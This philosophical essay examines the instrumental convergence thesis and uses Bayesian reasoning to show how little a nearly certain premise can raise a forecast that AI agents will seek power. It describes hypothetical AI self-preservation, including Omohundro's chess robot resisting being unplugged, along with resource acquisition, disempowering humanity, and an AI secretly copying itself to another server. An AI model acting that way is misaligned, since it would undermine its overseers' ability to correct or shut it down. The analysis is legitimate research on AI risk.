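# Can a nearly certain premise change what we should expect of AI? The evidential force of the weak instrumental convergence thesis

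## What is the weak instrumental convergence thesis, and how certain is it?

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the instrumental convergence thesis is roughly the claim that intelligent agents with very different goals would still find many of the same things useful, above all power, resources and their own continued existence. Writers who worry about advanced AI rely on the thesis because, if a strong enough version is true, an AI system could come into conflict with people even if no one gave it a hostile purpose. Almost everyone in the debate accepts some version of the thesis, but they disagree about which version is true and what follows from it.

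A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the tax return as an everyday example. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with raising children, finishing a novel or whatever else the taxpayer cares about. So people with different final goals converge on the same instrumental goal of filing.

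### From useful things to likely behaviour

Bostrom credits the pioneering work to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he concluded that the robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. He allowed for "perverse"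 goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

Each of these formulations moves from a claim about having resources to a claim about acquiring them. The lecture links the two claims with "because" (AIs will want to acquire resources because having more of them serves almost any goal), while *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, links them with "therefore".

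Bostrom's definition, which most later writers quote, combines the same two claims. The first is about what would help an agent. Across many different final goals and circumstances, there are certain instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". The five he names are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom takes this first claim to imply a second, about what agents will do, which is that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

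J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes two theses about Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be valuable for Sia. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that it will probably be rational for her to pursue them. Gallow holds that any argument for catastrophe needs the second thesis, and that the first does not imply it, because pursuing these things has downsides and can fail.

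David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a third step. He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit. Neither settles how much power an agent would seek. Most people pursue money, but far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody tries to take permanent control of the world. An argument that AI will disempower humanity therefore also needs the claim that AI would seek enough power to do so, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The table lists these names beside three plainer labels.

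| Label | Content | Gallow | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak thesis (W) | For most final goals, having power, resources or continued existence would raise the chance of achieving the goal. | Convergent instrumental value | Goal Realization |
| Strong thesis (S) | A wide range of capable AI agents are likely actually to pursue power, resources or continued existence. | Instrumental convergence proper | Goal Pursuit |
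| Catastrophic version of S | They are likely to pursue these things to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. | (no separate name) | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

The match in the middle row is imperfect because Gallow's second claim is about what it would be rational for Sia to do, whereas S is a forecast of what AI agents will do. To get from Gallow's claim to S, we have to assume that the agents reason about means and ends well enough to notice the reason and act on it. Bostrom covers this assumption by writing mainly about superintelligent agents, which he expects to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to them.

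If W strictly implied S, a reader who was 99% sure of W would have to be at least 99% sure that a wide range of capable AI agents will pursue power, resources or survival. Few people who find W obvious mean to accept that, but they can easily do so by accident because writers use the name "instrumental convergence" for both claims. Thorstad collects recent statements of the thesis by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo with Bales, all of which are only about usefulness. Bostrom's abstract instead presents the thesis as a claim about what agents "will pursue", so someone who reports accepting instrumental convergence may have accepted either claim.

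### How certain is W?

That depends on what one means by power, and on what one compares it with.

Suppose power is the ability to pursue your own ends effectively and without incurring costs. W is then close to true by definition, because an ability that costs nothing can never be a drawback, and an ability to achieve your ends plainly helps you achieve them. Gallow points out that little follows from this. Cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are instrumentally valuable in the same sense, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will by default carry candles or dance. Power in this sense is also relative to the agent's ends. Different ends make different things costly and different abilities effective, so an observer who does not know what Sia wants does not know what her power would look like either, and has no reason to think that more power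 for her means less for humanity.

Other writers define power as having more options available. Under this definition, W is a substantive claim that can be false. More options take longer to consider, and Gallow notes that it isn't irrational to prefer a curated list. An agent with many more options than its neighbours may also provoke resentment and competition, which it could reasonably see as a drawback. Bostrom had made similar concessions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and agents competing with others of similar power may find the resources already taken. His best illustration is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

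None of this refutes W, which allows exceptions because it is a claim about most goals. But it shows that on this reading W is an empirical generalisation about goals and circumstances. A careful person might give it a probability of 85% or 90%, compared with close to 100% for the definitional version.

### Resources, and the question "compared with what?"

Nathaniel Sharadin raises the most careful doubts about resources in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, although they seem a safer case for the thesis because matter and energy are useful for so many things. He questions the claim that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have, and he begins by asking what "promote" means.

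On the natural definition, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it above some baseline. Sharadin tries three baselines and finds a counterexample to each.

- The first baseline is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Imagine a job applicant who will get the post only by leaving the department alone. Doing nothing is exactly what wins the job, yet it cannot raise the probability above that of doing nothing.
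- The second is the chance of success if the agent does not perform the action in question. An applicant could secure a job by writing to the head of department or, failing that, to the dean. Writing to the head then fails to count as promoting the goal, because the applicant would otherwise have written to the dean with equal success.
- The third is the probability just before the action. Take an academic who is 88% likely to publish regularly, 10% likely to publish now and then, and 2% likely to publish nothing, with chances of tenure of 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively. The overall chance of tenure is about 91%. Publishing now and then would lower it to 75%, so it would count as working against tenure, although it is vastly better than publishing nothing.

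The remedy, which Sharadin takes from his earlier work with Finnur Dellsén, is to make every such claim a comparison. On this view, an action promotes a goal *rather than* some particular alternative, and never promotes a goal without such a contrast.

Sharadin finds it "very plausible" that acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but he calls the same claim "simply false" when the alternative is moderate resources. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars makes him no more likely to succeed than one dollar does. Extreme wealth would even defeat some goals, such as belonging to the middle class.

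Sharadin objects that the true comparison is not the frightening one. In his example, almost whatever a man named Brett wants, he will do better to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison, but this is no reason to avoid Brett unless he is about to face exactly that choice. Likewise, the advantage of vast resources over none should worry us only if AI agents will often have no third option, and people could prevent that by guaranteeing the agents a moderate income.

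On another account of promotion in the philosophical literature, an action promotes a goal when it makes the world match the goal more closely. Sharadin thinks this account does not support the argument for extreme resources any better. If he already has a million dollars, one more dollar does not bring the world closer to one in which he has bought his gum.

Bostrom partly answers this in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. As long as checking has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do, more resources keep raising the probability of success. This answer applies less well to the gum, because Sharadin wants it right now and has no time to keep checking. But many modest goals have no deadline, and for those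 Bostrom is right that more resources are always a little better. By his own account, though, the returns diminish steeply, so after a few rounds of checking almost any downside would outweigh the benefit. In a companion paper, Sharadin argues that even if reasons of this kind exist, they are probably very weak.

Some goals are open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and for these it seems natural that more resources are always better by a worthwhile margin. Sharadin is willing to suppose that this is true of *having* the resources, but he denies that it carries over to *pursuing* them, which is harder and can go wrong in worse ways. He also replies that an argument about almost all goals would need most possible goals to be open-ended, and that Bostrom never defends this. The reply is fair, but a similar objection applies to Sharadin. His examples show that goals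 with modest needs are easy to find, but not that most possible goals are like this, and it is not obvious how anyone would count them.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory article by defenders of the thesis, proposes one way of counting. The count covers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, in some simple programming language, that could serve as tractable measures of how good an outcome is. A class of strategies is convergent if at least 90% of these measures have their best findable strategy inside it. Readers are meant to judge whether 90% looks right "in an intuitive sense", not to run the count. This standard is stricter than W because it concerns the best strategy, not merely a helpful one. Arbital illustrates the difference with a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get you there but which you should not buy if someone else is selling one for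 $400.

The case for continued existence is similar to the case for resources. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, and exceptions, such as an agent that wants to be switched off, seem rare. Goal preservation, which is also on Bostrom's list, is more contested. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their present goals, while Gallow finds some support for goal preservation even in agents with random desires. W as defined above does not include goal preservation, so this dispute does not affect it.

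### The price of certainty

The claim that some resources are better than none for most goals seems to deserve a probability of at least about 99%, and so does the claim that the ability to get what you want is worth having if it has no drawbacks. But these claims are just as true of agents that never harm anyone. Omohundro applies his reasoning to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. The version of the thesis that would bear directly on a conflict with humanity is that vast resources are much better than moderate ones for almost every goal, and that version has the least support.

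The weak instrumental convergence thesis (W) is nearly certain because it is so weak that hardly any fact about an agent's goals or circumstances could make it false. Those are the facts a forecaster would want to know, so W provides little information by itself. It could still matter in combination with other premises. Whether it does is a question about evidence, and answering it requires some terms from probability theory.

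A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.25 that her neighbours are away on holiday, which is equivalent to odds of 1:3. At nine in the evening she sees that their windows are dark. She thinks the chance of dark windows is 0.9 if the neighbours are away and 0.3 if they are at home. The probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true is called the likelihood of that hypothesis. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the Bayes factor, which is 3 here. Ana multiplies her old odds by the Bayes factor to get new odds of 3:3, so her credence rises to 0.5. If dark windows had been equally probable whether the neighbours were away or at home, the Bayes factor would have been 1 and her credence would not have changed.

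H is the forecast that AI agents of the kind under discussion will seek power against their overseers' wishes. Nearly everyone agrees that W is true, at least in its more cautious versions, but people hold very different credences in H. Some think W makes power-seeking the default expectation. Others think the forecast depends entirely on premises about the goals AI systems actually acquire and the disadvantages to them of seeking power. The question is whether a premise as close to certain as W can change the credence anyone ought to have in H, and if so, by how much.

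## How far can a nearly certain premise move a credence?

If you are 95% sure of W, your credence in H already depends almost entirely on how likely you think H is if W is true, so learning that W is true can't add much to it. Two short derivations give the limit.

### Two limits

P(H|W) stands for your credence in H on the supposition that W is true, and P(H|not-W) for your credence in H on the supposition that W is false. If your credences are consistent, your overall credence in H is an average of these two, weighted by how probable you think W and not-W are:

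P(H) = P(W) × P(H|W) + P(not-W) × P(H|not-W)

This is the law of total probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) lists among the immediate consequences of the definition of conditional probability. Since P(W) equals 1 − P(not-W), we can substitute one for the other and rearrange:

P(H|W) − P(H) = P(not-W) × [P(H|W) − P(H|not-W)]

The left-hand side is the incremental force of W, meaning the amount by which learning W would change your credence in H. The expression in square brackets is the counterfactual difference, meaning how far your credence in H given W exceeds your credence in H given not-W. To get from the counterfactual difference to the incremental force, you multiply by your doubt about W. (Which of the two deserves the name "evidence" is disputed, but the equation holds whatever we call them.)

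Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the shift can't exceed P(not-W). Learning W can move a credence by at most five percentage points, up or down, for someone who was already 95% sure of W, and by at most one point for someone who was 99% sure.

Bayes' theorem gives another limit. According to the theorem,

P(H|W) = P(H) × P(W|H) / P(W)

Because P(W|H) can't be more than 1, Bayes' theorem implies that P(H|W) can't be more than P(H)/P(W). This limit is the tighter of the two whenever H is less probable than W. If P(W) is 0.95 and P(H) is 0.20, P(H|W) could be as high as 0.25 under the five-point rule, but only about 0.21 under Bayes' theorem. P(H|W) would equal this limit only if H guaranteed W. H doesn't quite guarantee W, because AI agents might seek power for its own sake, or by mistake, even if power didn't help with most goals.

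The table gives the ceilings for someone whose credence in H starts at 0.20.

| Credence in W beforehand | Highest possible credence in H after learning W | Largest possible Bayes factor in favour of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 2.67 |
| 0.85 | 0.235 | 1.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.211 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.202 | 1.01 |

The version of W that defines power as having more options belongs near the second row, and the versions that are true almost by definition belong in the last row or below it. A premise can double a credence of 0.20 only if its own initial probability is 0.5 or less. The strong thesis could be a premise of that kind. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes instrumental convergence in a form strong enough for the argument that AI will disempower humanity. If he is right, the strong thesis is still open to doubt, so establishing it could change people's credences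 a lot.

These limits follow from the axioms of probability, which both subjective and objective Bayesians accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that subjective Bayesians permit any coherent starting credences, while objective Bayesians add further rules, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The axioms alone do not determine how probable H is, so a person who is 95% sure of W can coherently give H a credence of 2% or of 90%.

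### Learning W and learning not-W

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ruth is 95% sure that power would help with most final goals. If it would, she thinks there is a 21% chance that AI agents will seek power against their overseers' wishes. If it would not, she thinks there is only a 1% chance, because she can't see why many agents would bother. Her credence in H is therefore

0.95 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.20

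If Ruth learns that W is true, her credence in H rises by one percentage point, from 0.20 to 0.21. Her odds go from 0.25 to about 0.266, a Bayes factor of about 1.06. If she learns instead that W is false, her credence falls by nineteen points, from 0.20 to 0.01, a Bayes factor of about 25 against H.

Ruth's forecast can depend heavily on W and still barely change if she learns that W is true, because she is already nearly certain of it. Her credence in H would be 0.01 if she were sure that W was false and 0.21 if she were sure that it was true, a counterfactual difference of 0.20. Between those points, each percentage point of credence in W adds a fifth of a percentage point to her credence in H. Her credence in W is 0.95, so becoming sure that W is true would raise her credence in H by only one percentage point, while becoming sure that it is false would lower it by 19.

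The straight line also covers the more realistic case in which Ruth reads a good argument about W and becomes more confident without becoming certain. The rule for this case is Jeffrey conditioning, which takes the same weighted average as before but uses the new credence in W. It is named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who thought that evidence is often too vague to justify certainty. If a defence of W raises Ruth's credence in W from 95% to 99%, her credence in H rises from 0.200 to 0.208. If a sceptical paper instead lowers her credence in W to 90%, her credence in H falls to 0.190.

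We can also understand the asymmetry by considering what Ruth should expect before she learns whether W is true. Her credence has a 95% chance of rising by 0.01 and a 5% chance of falling by 0.19, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.0095. They must be equal, because if Ruth expected her credence to be higher tomorrow, on average, she would already have a reason to raise it today. A very probable premise can therefore raise her credence only slightly, unless learning that the premise is false would lower it enormously.

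It also follows that W can support H only if not-W would count against H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation illustrates this principle with a forensic psychiatrist who is asked about a father suspected of abuse. If the psychiatrist treats the child's accusation as evidence of guilt, he can't also treat a denial as evidence of guilt. Ruth satisfies the principle, but it requires only that W and not-W shift her credence in H in opposite directions, and the sizes of those shifts can be very different.

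The same reasoning applies outside AI. Scientists value a prediction that could easily have failed. When observers of the 1919 solar eclipse found that the Sun deflects starlight, as Einstein had predicted, the result surprised physicists and greatly strengthened the case for general relativity. By contrast, a researcher could test whether all ravens are black by picking an object that isn't black and checking whether it is a raven. Finding that it isn't would support the hypothesis, because a non-black raven would have refuted it. But the support would be tiny, because nearly all non-black objects are things like shoes and lemons, and the researcher was almost sure of the result beforehand. Similarly, even if H predicted W with complete certainty, W would support H only slightly, because we were already almost sure of W.

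### Percentage points and weight of evidence

Some statisticians think percentage points are a bad measure of support. I. J. Good objects in *Weight of Evidence* that they treat a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 the same as a rise from 3/4 to 1, although the second reaches certainty and seems to need much stronger evidence. He prefers the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which he calls the weight of evidence. Alan Turing used the same quantity to break German naval codes in the Second World War and named its unit the ban. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5/4. Good thinks this is about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive.

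Learning W gives Ruth about a quarter of a deciban of evidence for H, well below the smallest amount Good thinks she could notice. Learning not-W would give her about 14 decibans against H. For a person who starts with H at 0.20, learning W could supply a whole deciban only if they had given W a probability of about 0.84 or less.

So the choice of measure makes no difference for Ruth. But it matters when a hypothesis starts out very close to 0 or 1, where a nearly certain premise can be fairly strong evidence by Good's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem has figures that illustrate this, although it uses them for a different purpose. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying. About 94% of them were under 75. Suppose you learn that the person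 was under 75, which you already thought 94% likely. The chance of death falls to about 0.40%. That is a drop of less than half a percentage point, well within the six-point limit, but the risk has more than halved.

The same thing can happen when credence in H is already high. Suppose someone is 95% sure of W and 90% sure of H. Learning W could raise her credence in H to at most 94.7%, but this would double her odds from 9:1 to 18:1. In general, W can have a large Bayes factor in favour of H only when a person's doubt about H is nearly as small as her doubt about W. Learning W could then remove much of her remaining doubt about H. But she already expected power-seeking before she learned W, so this case doesn't help anyone who wants to use W to persuade undecided people.

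### Probable overall, or probable on every hypothesis?

People who call W nearly certain may mean that it is probable overall, averaged over every hypothesis they take seriously. Or they may mean that it is probable on *each* of those hypotheses, so that people who disagree about AI would all have predicted it. These meanings are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

Ruth might divide her credence among three hypotheses, as in the table below.

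| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of W on this hypothesis | Credence after learning W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking is common among AI agents | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.211 |
| Power-seeking is rare among AI agents | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.789 |
| Power is useless for most goals | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

To get the last column, she multiplies each starting credence by the probability of W on that hypothesis, which gives 0.198, 0.7425 and 0. She then divides each number by their total, 0.9405, so that her credences add up to 1 again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes the same procedure as dropping the excluded possibilities to zero and rescaling the rest by a common factor. Rescaling preserves ratios. Evidence that is compatible with two possibilities doesn't favor either one, so someone who thought one of them twice as probable as the other should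 go on thinking so.

Ruth's odds between "common" and "rare" were 0.20 to 0.75, or 4 to 15, before she learned W, and they are the same afterwards. She ruled out the hypothesis that power is useless and divided its five percentage points between the other two in proportion to their earlier credences. "Power-seeking is rare" gained nearly four points, and "power-seeking is common" gained about one. People who expect AI agents to seek power can truthfully say that W supports their view, and so can people who expect the opposite, because W supports both against a third view that hardly anyone holds.

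If W is probable on every hypothesis in dispute, this result doesn't depend on Ruth's particular credences. When two hypotheses each give W a probability of at least 0.99, the Bayes factor between them must lie between 0.99 and about 1.01, however probable either was to begin with. Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, don't measure evidence by changes in credence, because starting credences vary from person to person. They only compare how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. On their view too, W is no evidence for "common" over "rare" in this example.

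If W is probable but not certain overall, it can still be very improbable given an unlikely hypothesis, and learning W can then count heavily against that hypothesis. Ruth was about 94% sure of W, but learning it still reduced her credence that power is useless from 0.05 to zero.

Which description fits the actual debate depends on why a given sceptic doubts H. Someone who doubts H for Gallow's reason, that pursuing power can cost too much or fail, is already about as confident in the cautious versions of W as anyone who fears AI, so proving W won't change their mind. Someone who doubts H because they have never seen why a machine would have any use for power gives W a lower probability to begin with, so W could change their mind. Omohundro's chess robot is a good argument to put to this second sceptic, but a much less useful one to put to Gallow.

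### Does W gain force in combination?

A defender of W might accept all this but reply that nobody uses W on its own. The defender could say that we combine W with other information, such as facts about an AI system's abilities or training, and that the combined evidence might be strong even if each piece is weak.

An example shows how this can be true without giving W much incremental force. Your neighbour Marta drives to work, and you are 99% sure that her car runs on petrol rather than diesel. You think there is a 10% chance that she will stay at home tomorrow, whichever fuel the car uses. Then you hear that the only filling station in the area has run out of petrol but still has diesel. You now put the chance that she stays at home at 60% if her car runs on petrol, and still at 10% if it runs on diesel. The news matters only because you think she has a petrol car, so the combination is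 strong.

But confirming that the engine runs on petrol changes your credence that Marta will stay at home by at most half a percentage point, whether you check before or after hearing the news. If you check afterwards, the news has already raised your credence from 0.10 to 0.595, because you were almost sure about the engine, and checking raises it to 0.60. If you check first, your credence stays at exactly 0.10 until you hear the news.

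Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives the general rule for adding up evidence of this kind. The weight of two items together is the weight of one plus the weight of the other *given* the one you already have. In Marta's case the total is about 11.3 decibans. If you check the engine first, it contributes nothing and the news contributes all 11.3. If you hear the news first, it contributes about 11.2 and the engine contributes less than a tenth of a deciban. (How to share out the credit when an argument needs several premises is a harder question, but no order of learning gives the engine a large share.)

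The limit on W survives the addition of other evidence because credences conditional on some evidence E are themselves probabilities and obey the same laws. We can therefore put E into every term of the earlier equation:

P(H|W and E) − P(H|E) = P(not-W|E) × [P(H|W and E) − P(H|not-W and E)]

The other evidence may greatly increase the counterfactual difference in the square brackets, as it did in Marta's case, from zero to 0.50. But we still have to multiply that difference by the remaining doubt about W. If you are 95% sure of W after taking E into account, then learning W can't move you by more than five percentage points, however much E increases the difference.

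Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may have limited predictive use. He thinks it is more predictive for agents who have a good chance of attaining absolute or near-absolute power. Suppose he is right and Ruth learns that a certain AI system has such a chance. Her credence that this system will seek power might jump from 0.20 to 0.50. W is part of the reason for the jump, just as Marta's petrol engine was part of the reason for expecting her to stay at home, but Ruth learned a fact about the system's position. If she is still 95% sure of W, then learning W as well could raise her credence from 0.50 to about 0.53 at most.

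A reader can also count W twice. Good gives the example of a juror who holds it against the accused that he is in the dock. The evidence at the trial will overlap with the reasons the police had for charging him, so the juror would be using the same evidence twice, and Good notes that the second use has a weight of zero. Similarly, a reader may arrive at a credence of 0.20 partly because she has absorbed the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. If she then meets the argument again in a new book and moves up to 0.30, she has made the same mistake as the juror.

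W has to become doubtful before learning that it is true can be informative. Suppose Ruth reads a large, careful study in which giving agents more resources hardly ever helped them achieve their goals, and her credence in W falls from 0.95 to 0.50. Assume that the study bears on H only through W, so that her credence in H is still 0.21 if W is true and 0.01 if it is false. Her overall credence in H then falls from 0.20 to 0.11. If she later learns that the study was faulty and that W is true after all, her credence in H rises to 0.21, which is a Bayes factor of about 2.2, or a little over 3 decibans. That is a noticeable change, but nine of the ten percentage points only reverse the drop caused by the faulty study, so she ends up just one point above where she was before reading it.

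## Can a premise be evidence if we already believed it?

In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for general relativity, his new theory of gravity, by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, shifts over time in a way that Newton's theory could not account for. Astronomers had known about this for more than half a century. Some had proposed an undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit, but, as Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* recounts, nobody confirmed such ideas. Mercury's orbit and the eclipse of 1919 both seem to be good evidence for general relativity, even though only the eclipse gave physicists a result they did not already know.

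The philosopher Clark Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, objected that Bayesians cannot make sense of this. Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, quotes the argument in full, and it takes only a few lines. Let E be a fact that everyone already knows, and let T be a new theory. The probability of E is 1, so the probability of E given T is also 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

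P(T|E) = P(T) × P(E|T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

So E leaves the credence in T unchanged. If evidence for a theory is whatever raises our credence in it, old evidence cannot support a new theory, a conclusion Glymour considered absurd. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

David Christensen (1999) points out in *Measuring Confirmation* that near-certainty about an observation causes almost the same trouble as complete certainty. So it doesn't help much to reply that nobody should be completely certain.

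W raises the same problem for anyone who is already 95% or 99% sure of it. If you asked Ruth why she gives H a credence as high as 0.20, she would probably say that power is useful for almost any goal. But learning that W is true would raise her credence in H by only one percentage point. Either she is wrong about what her forecast is based on, or a premise can support a forecast in a way that its incremental force does not measure.

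Garber notes that Glymour's argument raises two separate questions. One is how a fact Einstein already knew could increase his confidence in relativity in 1915, as it evidently did. The other is what it means to say that Mercury's orbit *still* supports relativity for a physicist who learned both as a student and whose confidence no longer changes when she thinks about them. Ruth is in the same position as this physicist.

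### Measuring what depends on W

In 1999, Christensen and the philosopher James Joyce both proposed measuring support by the counterfactual difference. For Ruth this difference is 0.20, although the incremental force of W is only 0.01. Joyce's entry on Bayes' theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the difference to measure "effective evidence". When it is large, the probability of the conclusion depends heavily on whether the premise is true.

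Christensen's example is a fair die that someone has rolled out of sight. Two of the three low numbers (1, 2 and 3) are odd, but only one of the three high numbers is, so the probability of an odd number is 2/3 if the roll was low and 1/3 if it was high. Suppose a glimpse of the die makes you 99% sure that the roll was low. Your credence in an odd number rises from 0.50 to about 0.663. Complete certainty that the roll was low would add only another third of a percentage point, so the incremental force has almost vanished. The counterfactual difference between a low roll and a high one is still 1/3.

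Christensen's explanation is that incremental force measures only the further support a premise could still give, and leaves out the support your credence already includes. If you think of a premise as a political donor, incremental force is like the size of the cheque the donor could still write, and the counterfactual difference is closer to how badly the campaign would have done without the donor. Christensen also uses the comparison with political donors, to argue that "how much support?" has no single answer. According to Christensen, Joyce regards both measures as legitimate and thinks they capture different concepts.

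This answers the question about Ruth well. She is right that her forecast rests on W, because she would have almost no reason to expect power-seeking if she gave W up. But the figure of 0.20 does not measure the strength of an argument for H.

Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson criticised the measure in 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem* credit Fitelson with showing that it can put two pieces of evidence in the wrong order. If one piece of evidence would make H more probable than another would, it seems that the first should count as stronger support for H, but the counterfactual difference can be larger for the second. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that a planned experiment will catch an AI system secretly copying itself to another server. Her credence in H would be 0.30 if it did and about 0.19 if it didn't, consistent with her present 0.20.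 The counterfactual difference is 0.11 for catching the system and 0.20 for W, even though catching the system would raise her credence to 0.30 and W can raise it only to 0.21.

The counterfactual difference gives the wrong answer about which discovery would do more to make Ruth expect power-seeking. It ranks W higher because W's falsity would lower the probability of H far more than a failed experiment would.

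Christensen discusses a difficulty, which he traces to the philosopher John Earman, that is more damaging to a case resting on the 0.20. If a hypothesis could not be true without some nearly certain fact, the counterfactual difference for any such fact is roughly the probability of the hypothesis itself. Suppose the fact is that working computers will exist next year. AI agents can't seek power next year without computers, so Ruth's credence in H is 0 on the supposition that there are none and 0.20 on the supposition that there are some. The counterfactual difference is therefore 0.20, the same as for W. But nobody would offer the existence of computers as a reason to expect AI agents to turn against their overseers. A large counterfactual difference can mean only that the forecast depends on the premise, and it depends on many premises that its opponents also accept.

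The measure also depends on what else a person believes. A walker might wonder whether deer live in a certain wood. Deer droppings would be good evidence that they do, and so would a shed antler found elsewhere. In Christensen's version of the case, the counterfactual difference is about 0.5 for each. When the walker finds the droppings, he becomes nearly sure that there are deer, and the difference for the antler drops almost to zero because he would now expect deer with or without it. Once he finds the antler as well, the difference for the droppings also drops. He then has two excellent pieces of evidence, but on this measure neither gives him much support.

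Something similar could happen to W. If Ruth spent years watching AI agents grab power, she might become 98% sure of H, and her confidence might no longer depend on whether power helps with *most* goals. The counterfactual difference for W would then be close to zero, even though the argument from usefulness would be no weaker.

The counterfactual difference can also rise because of other beliefs. Suppose you want to know whether a hidden die shows a six. The counterfactual difference for "it shows a multiple of three" starts at 1/2. If a reliable friend then tells you that the number is even, the difference rises to nearly 1, because six is the only even multiple of three. Similarly, someone who was sure that AI agents act on every reason they have, and that seizing power would have no downside for them, could have a counterfactual difference close to 1 for W, but most of it would come from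 those other beliefs.

Christensen concludes that our ordinary idea of evidence relies on a distinction between a specific piece of evidence and the background we take for granted, and that no measure based only on a person's credences can capture that distinction. He recommends the counterfactual difference as a tool for understanding support, but doesn't claim that it is a correct account of support.

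### What W would do for someone who doubted it

A simpler idea is to ask how much W would have raised Ruth's credence if she had not already believed it. Garber is content to assume that some version of this idea explains why Mercury's orbit still supports relativity. If we hadn't known about the orbit, learning about it would have made us more confident in the theory.

Consider Sam, who gives W a credence of only 0.40 but agrees with Ruth about everything that would follow from it. His credence in H is 0.21 if W is true and 0.01 if it is false, so overall it is

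0.40 × 0.21 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.09

If a good argument convinces Sam that W is true, his credence in H rises from 0.09 to 0.21, a Bayes factor of about 2.7. Ruth reads the same argument and ends up with the same credence in H, but she learns almost nothing from it.

Christensen reports two objections to saying that W supports H by twelve points for Ruth as well because it would have done so if she had been like Sam. One is that "if Ruth had not believed W" doesn't pick out any particular set of credences. The table shows how much the support depends on which set we choose, even if we hold fixed what she thinks would follow from W.

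| Credence in W beforehand | Credence in H beforehand | Credence in H after learning W | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.21 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.21 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 0.170 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.208 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

The other objection is that whatever would most realistically have made Ruth miss W might also have distorted her other beliefs. She is good at thinking about means and ends, so if she had never noticed that power is useful, that might be because she had no interest in AI or was very tired when she thought about it. Her credences in those circumstances wouldn't tell us much about how strong her reasons are now.

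Looking at how W affected Ruth's confidence when she first learned it doesn't help either. Earman and Eells suggested that known evidence supports a theory for a person if it raised their confidence in the past. Christensen replies with the example of the walker in the wood. The droppings made the walker nearly certain of deer, so the antler he found afterwards changed his confidence very little. If he had found the antler first, the droppings would have changed it very little instead. The order in which he found them can't determine which is better evidence for deer. Similarly, whether Ruth read Omohundro before or after she heard about some alarming experiment shouldn't determine how well W supports her forecast.

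These objections are serious if we want a single number for how strongly W supports H, but they matter much less if we ask how strongly W supports H for an actual person. Sam really is unsure whether power helps with most goals, so his credences aren't hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem describes this dependence on a person's credences as a general feature of the Bayesian view. "W is evidence for H" is short for "W is evidence for H relative to such-and-such a person's credences".

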